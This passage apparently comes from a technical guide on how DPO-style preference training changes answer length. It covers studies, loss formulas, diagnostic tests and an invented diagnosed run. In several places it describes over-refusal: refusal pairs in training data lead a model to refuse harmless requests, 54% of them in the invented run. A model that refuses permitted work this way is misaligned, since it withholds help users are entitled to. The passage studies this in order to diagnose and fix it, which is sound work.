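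Liu and colleagues report raw win rates on Arena-Hard for the three chat and instruct models, and these are less clear-cut. LD-DPO's answers were 9% to 13% shorter than DPO's, and it won 10.1%, 28.0% and 31.2% of comparisons, against 10.2%, 27.6% and 23.4% for DPO. Only the last difference, for Qwen2, is larger than the sampling error. They also tried ten values of $\alpha$ and seem to report the best one for each model, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

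The accuracy results are more convincing. LD-DPO's average score on eight benchmarks with known answers was 0.1 to 0.9 points above DPO's and 0.1 to 1.2 points above the SFT model's. These gains are small, but accuracy only had to stay the same to support the case for shorter answers.

One of the printed examples shows how extra text can lead to a wrong answer. In the prompt, Anne is cold and cold people are furry, and the question is whether Anne is furry. The DPO model wrote in its first step that she is, then discussed Bob, Dave and Gary, and after 231 tokens answered that it couldn't be determined. The LD-DPO model answered correctly in 43 tokens.

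Shortening answers helps only up to a point. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scores peaked at $\alpha = 0.5$. Below that, answers got only slightly shorter but scores fell, probably because the tokens past $l_p$ also carry information about why people preferred a response. The length penalty was more clearly too strong on the Qwen2 base model, where it reduced MT-Bench answers to 137 tokens and the score to 6.16, below the SFT model's 6.30 at 160 tokens.

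### Training on pairs in which the shorter answer always wins

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, went further and selected answers by length alone. They took two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, R1-Distill and DeepScaleR, and sampled two answers to each maths question. They then trained the models with SimPO on these pairs, using the shorter answer as the chosen response whether it was right or wrong.

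Mean response length fell by about 30% to 60% on GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Accuracy fluctuated during training but stayed within what Su and colleagues call an acceptable range. That standard is loose, but the training ignored correctness and could easily have done obvious damage.

It probably didn't because length is already closely related to correctness in these models. On MATH, DeepScaleR's correct answers averaged 2,460 tokens and its wrong ones 6,106. When Su and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and sorted them by length, the shortest was correct for more than 60% of questions for both models on both datasets. If one answer in a pair is right and the other wrong, the shorter one is therefore usually right. If both are right, training on the pair teaches the model to leave out unnecessary steps.

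This wouldn't work where short answers are no more likely to be good than long ones. In the speech experiment described earlier, the model ended up writing a quarter of the requested length because the judge preferred short answers.

Su and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in length to wrong answers, which have more to cut. These often come from hard questions on which the model tries one approach after another, so training can remove thousands of tokens without losing a correct answer. On GSM8K, DeepScaleR averages 1,375 tokens for correct answers and 3,069 for wrong ones. If 15% of its answers were wrong, and training shortened those by 70% and the correct ones by 15%, the mean length would fall by 31%, and wrong answers would account for about two thirds of the reduction.

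The explanation fits GSM8K better than MATH. On GSM8K, wrong answers shrank by a much larger percentage than correct ones. On MATH the percentages were similar, and wrong answers could then supply most of the saving only if they made up more than 29% of all answers. By Su and colleagues' counts, at most 27% of DeepScaleR's sampled answers to the MATH training questions were wrong. (The final tests allowed longer answers than this sampling did, so the wrong ones may have had more to lose.)

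Correct answers also became 10% to 25% shorter. This is the better evidence that brevity is useful, because a shorter wrong answer uses fewer tokens but is no more helpful.

### LCPO, and plain DPO on the same kind of pairs

In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used only correct answers in their training pairs. They had DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, answer each of 1,389 maths problems 16 times, and kept only the problems that the model solved every time. For each of these, they used the shortest answer as the chosen response and the longest as the rejected one. Since both are correct, they differ mainly in length.

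Their method, LCPO (length controlled preference optimization), uses no reference model. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the chosen and the rejected response. The loss is

$$
L = -\log \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)
$$

If the means are 0.8 and 0.75, the odds are 4 and 3, and the loss is −log(4/7), or about 0.56. The first term alone would give the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. Hong and colleagues argue that this loss interferes with learning a length preference, so they balance it with the same term for the rejected response.

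After 50 training steps on about 400 pairs, the small model's answers across six maths benchmarks were on average 57% shorter, and the large model's were 54% shorter. Average accuracy rose by 0.1 points for the small model and fell by 0.3 points for the large one. The large model's 2.7-point loss on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, is within the sampling error. It also lost 1.1 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and this loss is probably real because the test has about 14,000 questions.

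For anyone judging a DPO model, the most relevant result is a comparison run with standard DPO on the 7B model:

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.20 | 4,223 | 91.81 | 1,677 |
| SFT on the short answers | 91.00 | 3,844 | 89.41 | 805 |
| DPO | 92.00 | 2,823 | 92.84 | 1,059 |
| LCPO | 91.40 | 2,033 | 92.95 | 796 |

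DPO cut response length by a third or more and left accuracy about the same. So a large drop in length after DPO can be the intended effect of training on pairs whose chosen responses are short. Such pairs don't always shorten responses, though. DPO on Zhang and colleagues' pairs, which also favoured short answers, tripled the output length.

### Where shortening begins to cost accuracy

None of these models came close to answering in a few words, so for evidence on still shorter answers we have to turn to reinforcement learning. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many versions of three small models with length penalties of different strengths. In most cases accuracy rose with average length up to a peak, then levelled off or fell. One model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, but 19.5%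 when trained without a penalty, with over 12,000 tokens per answer.

Nohara and colleagues explain both sides of the peak by sampling several answers to each question, then checking whether the most common answer is right and how many samples differ from it. In the longest outputs, the most common answer was right more often, but more of the samples differed from it. In the shortest, the samples also varied, but because the model hadn't converged on any answer, and the most common one was often wrong. For example, ten long attempts at a problem might give the right answer six times and four different wrong ones, while ten attempts that are too short might give five different answers twice each.

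The peak isn't at a fixed number of tokens, even for one model and one benchmark. Hong and colleagues also tested L1, an earlier reinforcement learning method that trains a model either to hit a token budget (L1-Exact) or to stay below one (L1-Max). These are results for the 7B models:

| Training | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
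| None | 1,677 | 91.81 | 13,411 | 51.46 |
| LCPO | 796 | 92.95 | 6,892 | 48.75 |
| L1-Exact | 3,320 | 92.34 | 3,442 | 21.04 |
| L1-Max | 1,640 | 92.42 | 3,560 | 25.00 |

Both L1 models lost more than half of their accuracy on the hard problems and none on the easy ones. But in *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the same 7B model to write even less. It averaged 3,230 tokens on AIME 2024 and scored 55.62%. A model that writes about 3,500 tokens can evidently be either badly damaged or as good as before.

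Their recipe had to be changed before it worked. At first, the only penalty was a reward of zero for any answer over 4,000 tokens. In a run with this penalty, answer length levelled off at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Late in training, the model solved nearly 40% of the questions on all 16 attempts, usually with short answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude that it overfitted to these easy questions and became too brief for the harder ones.

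This explanation is incomplete. When all 16 answers earn the same reward, none is above the group's average, so by the paper's formula the question should hardly change the model. Still, when such questions were replaced with others, answer length fell quickly at first and then rose again towards the limit. The full recipe, which also changed how large an update the training allows, recovered the accuracy that the simpler version had lost.

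Researchers use "under-thinking" in two senses. Su and colleagues use it for answers that are too short for a hard question. In their comparison of two models on MATH, DeepScaleR wrote 6,646 tokens on questions that it sometimes solved and the other model never did, but only 5,846 on questions that neither model ever solved, which presumably needed longer answers.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, use "under-thinking" to describe a model that keeps dropping promising ideas to start new ones, which makes answers longer. They found points where the model changed direction and made it continue with its earlier idea by making words such as "wait" almost impossible to generate. If that led to the right answer, they used the new continuation as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. Training on these pairs reduced token use by 19% to 35% on average across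 four models and raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points. So a report of "under-thinking" is not evidence that a model's answers are too short.

### Tests that separate concise from collapsed

These results suggest some tests for a model whose answers have become shorter. Each compares the DPO model with the SFT model on the same prompts.

| Test | How to run it | Sign of collapse | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
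| Accuracy holds | Use problems with known answers, including hard ones | Accuracy falls by more than the sampling error | Evidence, some of it from DPO |
| Length varies with difficulty | Compare median lengths on easy and hard prompts | Hard prompts get hardly more text than easy ones | Evidence from reasoning models, inference for chat |
| Repeated answers agree | Sample the same question several times | Final answers scatter more than the SFT model's | Evidence from reinforcement learning, inference for DPO |
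| Required facts and steps remain | List them before reading the answers | The model leaves out items that the SFT model included | Inference |
| The model can expand | Ask it for more detail | The answer stays short or gains only padding | Inference |

Accuracy is the test with the most evidence behind it, and the maths model that collapsed to 45.7 tokens would have failed it. The test needs some hard problems, because on GSM8K the L1 models look no more damaged than the original. It also needs many problems. With 500 problems and accuracy near 50%, only a drop of about six points or more stands out clearly from sampling error, although comparing the two models problem by problem helps detect smaller drops.

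In the second test, length that doesn't rise with difficulty suggests damage, but length that does rise doesn't show that a model is healthy. L1-Exact wrote about 3,400 tokens whether the problem came from primary school or a competition, which rightly suggested that something was wrong. But L1-Max wrote twice as much on the hard problems as on the easy ones and was almost as badly damaged. A healthy model can also fail the test. Before training, Hong and colleagues' 7B model wrote more on the easiest of five difficulty levels than on the next two, and its length rose steadily with difficulty only after training. Su and colleagues' results suggest choosing hard prompts that the SFT model can sometimes solve, because length is erratic on those it never solves.

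For chat, checking answers against the list of required facts and steps matters more than measuring accuracy on benchmarks. A model can pick the right option in a multiple-choice test and still leave out half of the instructions for descaling a kettle. The main support for this check is that Lu and colleagues found missing content when they read SimPO's very short dialogue answers. Their DPO + SFT model, whose short answers won most often, would be a good case to try the check on.

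Asking for more detail helps distinguish a model that stops early from one that can no longer write a full answer. The added text needs checking against the same list, because a damaged model may just repeat itself. If the model doesn't add detail, its knowledge may still be intact, because DPO may have taught it to ignore requests about length. A model that gives the missing steps only on request is still a poor default for users who don't know that anything is missing, though a developer may be able to fix this by adding a line to the prompt.

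## Finding the cause of very short answers

If a model's answers have become too short and lack needed content, it makes sense to look for the cause with checks that take minutes before trying those that need another training run. A wrong software setting can shorten every answer even when the model is undamaged. If the software is fine, the cause may be the preference pairs, the way the loss treats the end token, or overfitting.

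### Faults outside the model's weights

A chat template is the fixed text that marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. If a faulty template closes the assistant's turn before the model has written anything, the model may produce the end token at once because the prompt already marks the answer as finished. Answers to nearly all prompts are then usually empty or very short, including answers to prompts that clearly need a long one.

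The software ends an answer when the model writes a stop string, even if the model would have continued. If a blank line is a stop string, every answer ends after its first paragraph. A token cap that is too low also cuts answers off, often mid-sentence, and many answers then have exactly the same number of tokens.

Most generation software can record whether an answer ended with the end token, a stop string or the length cap. If nearly all the short answers ended with the end token, the stop strings and the cap didn't cause the problem. Printing the exact tokens the model receives shows whether the template matches the format of its training data.

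Another quick test is to run the SFT model through the same software. If its answers are also much shorter than before, the software is the likely cause. If its answers are normal, the template or generation settings could still be the cause, because each model's folder can contain its own. If the DPO model still gives short answers when loaded with the SFT model's template and settings, the problem is in the weights.

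### Preference pairs

The simplest fault in the data is that the chosen and rejected responses are swapped. This can happen when someone merges datasets that store them in different orders. DPO then trains the model towards the worse answers, which are often shorter because chosen responses tend to be longer in public preference data.

A swap won't show up in the training curves, because held-out pairs from the same file are swapped too. A better test is to take 100 random pairs, hide the labels, pick the better answer in each pair and count the matches. At the 65% agreement between human raters that Rafailov and colleagues found, correct labels would give about 65 matches and swapped labels about 35, with a sampling error of about 5. If only a fifth of the pairs were swapped, the expected count would be 59, which is too close to 65 for a test of this size to distinguish, so testing each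 source dataset separately helps.

Correct labels can also cause trouble if the chosen response is usually the shorter one. Lu and colleagues saw this in the run mentioned earlier that used only such pairs. The pairs were one of two subsets of about 27,000 that they took from UltraFeedback. In the other, the chosen response was always the longer one. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT on each subset and on the full dataset. They also trained it on the pairs with shorter chosen responses using SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from both responses:

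| Benchmark | SFT model | DPO, all pairs | DPO, chosen longer | DPO, chosen shorter | SamPO, chosen shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 37.17 | 43.76 | 37.89 | 6.00 | 33.93 |
| GSM8K | 40.56 | 42.61 | 41.24 | 34.50 | 41.70 |
| PiQA | 81.39 | 81.77 | 81.28 | 77.09 | 81.18 |
| TruthfulQA | 33.78 | 35.86 | 38.68 | 30.48 | 36.35 |
| MMLU | 55.53 | 55.85 | 55.86 | 54.87 | 55.50 |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The drop in IFEval score from 37.17 to 6.00 accounts for about two thirds of the total damage. The dataset's smaller size can't explain this drop, because the subset of the same size with longer chosen responses didn't cause a similar one.

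These are benchmark scores, not output lengths, so they don't prove that the answers became short. Very short answers would fail many IFEval instructions, but so would repetitive or garbled ones. The GSM8K score even counts against extreme brevity. The model kept 85% of its original score on these maths problems, which would be hard if it answered everything in a few words. (The GSM8K prompts contained eight worked examples, though, which may have induced it to write out its working.)

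The SamPO result suggests that the length of the rejected responses contributed to the damage. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 200, DPO pushes 100 token probabilities up and 200 down, while SamPO pushes 100 up and 100 down. Training with SamPO on the same pairs left the average score almost unchanged (49.73, compared with 49.69 before training). So pairs with shorter chosen responses are risky mainly when the loss sums over all tokens.

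Other experiments suggest that such pairs don't always do damage. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) used a reward model to relabel pairs of Reddit summaries. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%, and trained a small Google model on each set with DPO and several alternatives. They report sizable gains over the SFT model for every mix, but for all the methods together, not DPO alone. When the pairs favoured short summaries, their methods that learn from a reward model's scores did better than DPO.

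This test was milder than that of Lu and colleagues because at least a fifth of the pairs still favoured the longer summary, and because Fisch and colleagues used validation data to choose the best $\beta$ from values between 0.01 and 100. The best value tended to be higher when fewer pairs favoured the longer summary, which suggests that developers whose pairs seldom favour the longer response should keep the model closer to the reference model.

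You can test whether short chosen responses are the cause by training the same SFT model on an equally large subset in which the chosen response is longer as often as it is shorter, by similar amounts. If the answers stay short, the length difference in the pairs isn't the main cause. You can't safely infer the cause from the pairs alone, since Zhang and colleagues' byte-level model gave longer answers after DPO on pairs that favoured short ones.

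Short training responses are not a problem in themselves. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut off both responses in each pair and kept only the opening. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on a public set of about 80,000 pairs and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of each response kept | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
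|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 22.37 | 21.45 |
| 100% | 23.92 | 24.90 |
| 50% | 24.15 | 25.19 |
| 40% | 23.57 | 24.85 |
| 33% | 23.43 | 23.51 |
| 25% | 20.96 | 21.13 |

Keeping only 40% or 50% of each response did little harm. But DPO on the full responses had raised the raw win rate by only 1.55 points, about the size of the sampling error, so there was little improvement to lose. Qi and colleagues don't report output lengths for these models either.

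The truncated pairs also differ from Lu and colleagues' pairs. Qi and colleagues shortened both responses by the same proportion, so the chosen response was no more likely than before to be the shorter one. If the cut also removes the end tokens, as the paper's formulas imply, the model is never trained on an early end token. The two experiments are therefore compatible.

Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the information about which response is better is near the beginning of the responses. They also compared a DPO-trained model with its SFT version and found the largest differences in the first tokens. Shao and colleagues found the same with other models. This matters if some of the chosen responses are short refusals, which are common in safety data. A typical pair has "I can't help with that" as the chosen response and a long, harmful answer as the rejected one. The model can learn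 to begin with "I can't", which makes a short answer very likely. If the model generalizes this too far, it will also refuse harmless requests.

This explanation is an inference from where DPO changes the model most, but you can easily check it by counting how many of the trained model's short answers to harmless prompts begin with a refusal. If hardly any do, refusals in the data are not the cause. If many do, the next step is to count the refusals among the chosen responses and retrain without those pairs.

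Qi and colleagues tried a decoding method in which the DPO model wrote the first tokens of an answer and the reference model wrote the rest. Reversing the order gives another useful test, in which the SFT model writes the first five or ten tokens and the DPO model continues. If the answers return to their normal length, the fault is in how the DPO model begins. If they still stop early, the DPO model has probably become too likely to end an answer, regardless of the opening words.

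### End tokens in the loss

Both responses in a pair normally finish with the end token. DPO makes this token more likely after the chosen response and less likely after the rejected one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this a conflicting objective in *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, which covers models with up to 115 billion parameters. They exclude both end tokens from the DPO loss to make training more stable, but they don't measure how much this helps.

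The idea comes from Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models. Meta's researchers had seen models stop abruptly, or repeat themselves at the end of an answer, when end tokens counted in the loss.

The same tokens can cause both problems because DPO can raise the probability of the end token in some places and lower it in others. Suppose the chosen response is "Use vinegar." and the rejected one is "Use vinegar. First unplug the kettle", followed by further instructions. The gradient terms for the shared words cancel exactly, because the same tokens follow the same context in both responses. After "vinegar.", the chosen response has the end token where the rejected one has "First", so this pair teaches the model to stop there. If there are many such pairs, the model may also begin to end other answers after the first sentence.

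At the ends of responses, DPO can have the opposite effect and make answers longer. The push on the end token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If $p$ is 0.95 after both the chosen and the rejected response, the upward push after the chosen one and the downward push after the rejected one are equally strong, at 0.05. Once training has lowered $p$ after the rejected response to 0.5, the downward push there is 0.5, ten times as strong as the upward push. If the model doesn't distinguish well between the two endings, it becomes less likely to stop after either.

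Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) observed this in *TD-DPO*, a study of Chinese-language models that conduct conversations with autistic children. They used DPO to stop the models from agreeing with a child's mistakes. There were 912 training pairs, whose chosen and rejected responses averaged about 16 and 13 characters. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 182 test dialogues. "Repetition" is the rate of repeated four-token sequences:

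| Training | Mean tokens | Answers of 30 tokens or more | Repetition | Answers without the unwanted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.54 | 2.20% | 0.98% | 58.24% |
| DPO | 17.76 | 10.44% | 4.13% | 86.81% |
| SimPO | 7.94 | 1.10% | 0.36% | 77.47% |
| TD-DPO | 7.75 | 0.55% | 0.33% | 92.31% |

DPO achieved much of what Lai and colleagues wanted, but the answers became almost twice as long and more repetitive. When the researchers gave the models the reference answers up to the last word, the DPO model was much less likely than the SFT model to produce the end token next.

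The chosen responses were slightly longer than the rejected ones, which may have contributed to the increase in answer length. But training on the same pairs with SimPO made answers shorter, so the pairs alone don't explain the increase. A small group of runaway answers could. The share of answers with 30 tokens or more rose by 8.24 percentage points, and mean length rose by 8.22 tokens. If each of those additional long answers grew by about 100 tokens, they would account for the whole increase with no change in the other answers.

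TD-DPO, Lai and colleagues' method, doubles the weight of tokens in the rejected response that differ from the chosen response and halves the weight of those that the two share. With TD-DPO, the end token's probability stayed close to its value in the SFT model. This fits the explanation that shared tokens cause a conflict, but TD-DPO reweights many tokens at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the end token.

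Long responses can also lose their end tokens by accident, when the training software cuts every response at a maximum length. The model then gets no training in ending long answers. Counting the responses that are exactly at the limit will show whether this has happened. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using only examples with fewer than 8,192 tokens.

You can check for an end-token problem by giving the SFT and DPO models the same held-out chosen responses and comparing the end token's probability after each sentence. If the probability is higher in the DPO model after sentences in the middle of a response, that model has become too likely to stop early, while a lower probability after the last sentence means it has become too likely to continue. If neither has changed, the end token isn't the direct cause, although the DPO model may still begin its responses in ways that lead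 to short answers.

It also helps to forbid the end token for, say, the first 100 tokens. If the model then writes a sensible answer, it can still answer but normally stops too early. Retraining with the end tokens left out of the loss can confirm that they caused the problem. Leaving them out doesn't completely protect the end token's probability, which still shifts when the probabilities of other tokens change.

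### Likelihood displacement and overfitting

In likelihood displacement, chosen responses lose probability even though the loss falls. Fisch and colleagues prove that nearly all of the probability can go to responses that aren't in the training data. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can change the probability of each response independently. The loss then approaches its minimum of zero if the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and the chosen responses keep some probability, however small.

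For example, suppose DPO makes a chosen response a million times less likely and the rejected one $10^{50}$ times less likely. Their log-ratios are about −13.8 and −115.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is about 10.1 and the loss is only 0.00004, although the model will practically never write the chosen response. A larger $\beta$ can slow this process but doesn't change the outcome.

In a real model, each parameter affects many responses, and developers usually stop after one or a few passes over the data. Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are still fairly realistic, because a model has billions of parameters and most pairs have only one label. The proof shows what the loss allows, but not what a typical run will reach or whether the responses that gain probability are short, repetitive or just strange.

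#### The bag-of-words model

Fisch and colleagues get a more specific prediction from a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. It gives each token $i$ a score $\theta_i$, and the probability of a response depends only on how often each token occurs in it. For responses of $n$ tokens,

$$
\log \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_i c_i(y)\,\theta_i - n \log \sum_i e^{\theta_i}
$$

where $c_i(y)$ is the number of times that token $i$ occurs. If the chosen and rejected responses have the same length, the last term cancels in the DPO loss. Each training step then changes $\theta_i$ in proportion to $c_i(y_w) - c_i(y_l)$, so the token with the largest surplus in the chosen response gains the most.

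Take an invented vocabulary of three words. The chosen response is "very very very good" and the rejected one is "very good bad bad". The surplus is 2 for "very", 0 for "good" and −2 for "bad", so training moves the three scores to $2t$, 0 and $-2t$, where $t$ measures how far it has gone. With $\beta = 0.1$:

| Progress $t$ | DPO loss | Probability of "very very very good" | Probability of "very very very very" |
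|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.371 | 7.6% | 56% |
| 2 | 0.184 | 1.7% | 93% |
| 3 | 0.087 | 0.25% | 99% |

The loss falls throughout training, but the chosen response gains probability only at first, so a developer who watches only the loss would miss the problem. Fisch and colleagues prove that the model moves towards repeating the token with the largest surplus, and that the chosen response loses probability faster when it is similar to the rejected one. This makes early stopping difficult, because training may already have gone too far on similar pairs while the model is still learning from the others.

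This proof predicts repetition, not short answers, because it assumes that all responses have the same length. Adding an end token to the example wouldn't change this. The token would occur once in each response, so its surplus would be zero, and it would lose probability to "very" just as "good" does.

#### The "3D-properties" paper

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) also finds that probability moves to responses outside the training pairs. The three Ds in the title are a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, the degradation of DPO into merely suppressing those responses, and the dispersion of probability to unseen ones. Part of the paper's argument relies on the same ratio of sensitivities as the case for LD-DPO and has the same weakness, but its simulation doesn't depend on that ratio.

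Yan and colleagues trained a small neural network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. At the start, each of the other eight had a probability of 12%. The chosen responses became more likely early in training, but later both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely, and the unseen ones became more likely. Yan and colleagues suggest that in a language model, the chosen response becomes less likely because it shares many tokens and patterns with the rejected one.

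The problem was milder when the chosen and rejected responses were both fairly likely at the start of training, as they are when the model has written them itself. The simulated responses have no length, so this experiment predicts strange output but not specifically short output.

#### The squeezing effect

When training lowers the probability of a token that is already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to the token that is already the most likely. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. It follows from the way a model converts logits into probabilities. A step of size $\eta$ that makes token $j$ less likely changes the logits by

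$$
\Delta z_j = -\eta\,(1-p_j), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\, p_i \quad \text{for } i \ne j
$$

so a token's logit rises in proportion to the probability it already has. This table shows one large step, with $\eta = 1$, for four invented tokens:

| Token | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68.3% | 43.9% |
| B | 30% | 25.3% | 44.2% |
| C | 9% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
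| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The step against D lowers D by less than one point but raises A by more than eight. Most of that gain comes from B and C, which training hadn't targeted. The step against A has no such effect. This may be why rejected responses do more harm when the model would hardly ever write them.

Squeezing can produce short answers if it raises the probability of the end token. After "Sure!", for instance, the end token may already be the SFT model's most likely next token, and squeezing would make it even more likely. In the middle of a sentence, where another token is the most likely, squeezing would produce monotonous or repetitive text instead.

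#### A case of repetition and how to test for displacement

These accounts fit one developer's informal report better than ordinary overfitting does. On Hugging Face, BramVanroy (2024) described a model trained with DPO on chosen responses from GPT-4 Turbo and rejected ones from a weaker model. The loss was only 0.021 on the training pairs and 0.013 on the validation pairs, and the model ranked the responses correctly in 99.5% of cases. Yet after one or two tokens, its answers often turned into an endless string of slashes and asterisks.

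The low validation loss was not a good sign here. BramVanroy used a $\beta$ of only 0.01. A pair with a loss of 0.013 has a margin of about 4.3, which at that $\beta$ means a gap of about 430 between the two log-ratios. For such a pair, training changed the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by a factor of more than $10^{180}$. A model that has moved so far can easily have changed in other ways too.

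Other developers suggested that $\beta$ was too high, that training had gone on too long or that the pairs were too easy to tell apart. The first two explanations fit poorly, since $\beta$ was low and the run lasted only one epoch. They also suggested that the software had misread part of the chosen responses and trained the model on stray symbols. Lowering the learning rate and removing one of the two datasets didn't solve the problem, and the discussion ended without an answer.

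Comparing the log-probabilities of held-out chosen responses under the reference model and the trained model tests for likelihood displacement. If training hasn't lowered them, displacement on these responses isn't the cause. A fall doesn't prove that displacement is the cause, because chosen responses often lose some probability in successful DPO runs. Displacement is a more likely cause if answers were a normal length at earlier checkpoints and shortened as the chosen responses lost probability.

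You can also score some of the new short answers with both models to see which have gained probability, then search the chosen responses for the same or similar text. If "Sure!" has become a thousand times more likely and many chosen responses consist of little else, the data are the simpler explanation. If no chosen response resembles it, displacement becomes more plausible. In both cases of DPO damage described here whose outputs are known, BramVanroy's and Lai and colleagues', the model repeated itself. For very short answers, it therefore makes sense to consider displacement after the data and the end token.

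### An invented run, diagnosed from its numbers

Suppose a developer trains a chat model with DPO and tests it on 500 harmless prompts. All the numbers here are invented. The held-out chosen responses in the table exclude refusals:

| Measurement | SFT model | DPO model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 190 | 96 |
| Median answer length (tokens) | 180 | 18 |
| 75th percentile of answer length (tokens) | 250 | 172 |
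| Answers that ended with the end token | 99% | 100% |
| Answers that begin with a refusal | 2% | 54% |
| End token's probability after sentences inside held-out chosen responses | 2% | 2% |
| End token's probability after their last sentence | 91% | 92% |
| Log-probability of their first five tokens | −7 | −10 |
| Log-probability of their remaining tokens | −205 | −203 |
| Median length if the SFT model writes the first five tokens | 180 | 176 |

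The developer used the same template and settings for both models, and every answer from the DPO model ended with the end token, so the software isn't the cause of the short answers. The median answer length has fallen by 90%, but a quarter of the answers still have 172 tokens or more, so the model hasn't become brief in general.

The end token's probabilities have hardly changed, so the model isn't too likely to stop once it has begun a normal answer. The chosen responses have become somewhat less likely overall, but only because their first five tokens have become about 20 times less likely. The later tokens have become slightly more likely, whereas general likelihood displacement would probably have lowered their probabilities too. When the SFT model writes the opening, the DPO model continues to almost the normal length, so the fault must be in how the DPO model begins its answers.

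Of the answers, 54% begin with a refusal instead of a normal opening. In a blind check of 100 training pairs, the developer's own choice matches the label in 66, so the labels are very unlikely to be swapped across the whole dataset. But 11% of the chosen responses in the dataset are refusals, which average 15 tokens and are paired with rejected responses that average 220. In the other pairs, the chosen responses average 195 tokens and the rejected ones 185. Over the whole dataset, the averages are about 175 and 189, which are too close to reveal the problem.

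The model has probably learned from the refusal pairs to refuse far too often. To check this, the developer trains the SFT model twice more, once without the refusal pairs and once without an equal number of other pairs chosen at random. If refusals fall back to about 2% only in the run without the refusal pairs, those pairs caused the short answers. If refusals fall in both runs, the original result may have depended on chance differences between runs, and the developer should repeat the original training with a new random seed.

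## Preventing and repairing length failures

Researchers developed most known remedies to stop DPO from making answers longer. Some give more weight to pairs with a short chosen response, so they could further damage a model whose answers are already too short. Before choosing a remedy, a developer needs to know whether answers have become too short or too long, and why.

Some length failures can be repaired without a new loss. Correcting a template, a stop string or a token cap takes very little work, and swapped labels only need to be switched back. If the model's end-token probabilities have shifted, leaving end tokens out of the loss is a small, suitable change. If none of these problems is the cause, the developer has to change the loss, the preference pairs or the amount of training.

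### R-DPO, a length penalty in the loss

The best-known correction is R-DPO, the length penalty of Park and colleagues. They derive it from the goal that DPO shares with reinforcement learning, which is to maximize the reward $r$ while staying close to the reference model. From the reward they subtract $\alpha$ for each of the response's $T$ tokens:

$$
\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y) - \alpha T\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})
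$$

Without the penalty, the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With the penalty, $r - \alpha T$ takes the place of $r$. In logarithms, this is

$$
\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y) - \alpha T}{\beta} - \log Z(x)
$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Solving for the reward gives

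$$
r(x,y) = \alpha T + \beta\,[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)] + \beta \log Z(x)
$$

As in ordinary DPO, the chosen response wins with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. With $\Delta$ for the ordinary DPO margin, the loss is

$$
L_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta + \alpha\,(T_w - T_l)\big)
$$

A length penalty raises the margin when the chosen response is longer. The extra term accounts for part of the preference for that response, so the model has less to learn from the pair.

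Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. At the start of training $\Delta$ is zero, so the R-DPO margin is 0.01 × (100 − 200) = −1. The loss is 1.313 instead of 0.693, and the pair's weight in the gradient is σ(1) = 0.73 instead of 0.5. If the longer response is the chosen one, the weight is σ(−1) = 0.27. These are the starting weights for other values of $\alpha$:

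| $\alpha$ | Chosen 100, rejected 200 tokens | Chosen 200, rejected 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The table suggests how large $\alpha$ should be. In MultiPref, the preference data that *BA-DPO* uses, the longer response won 73% of the comparisons in which it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. If the lengths always differed by 100 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.01 would balance the two directions at the start, because 73% × 0.27 is about equal to 27% × 0.73. At 0.02, the pairs that favour the short response would have almost three times as much total weight as those that favour the long one. In general, the balancing value is

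$$
\alpha = \frac{1}{\text{typical length difference}}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}
$$

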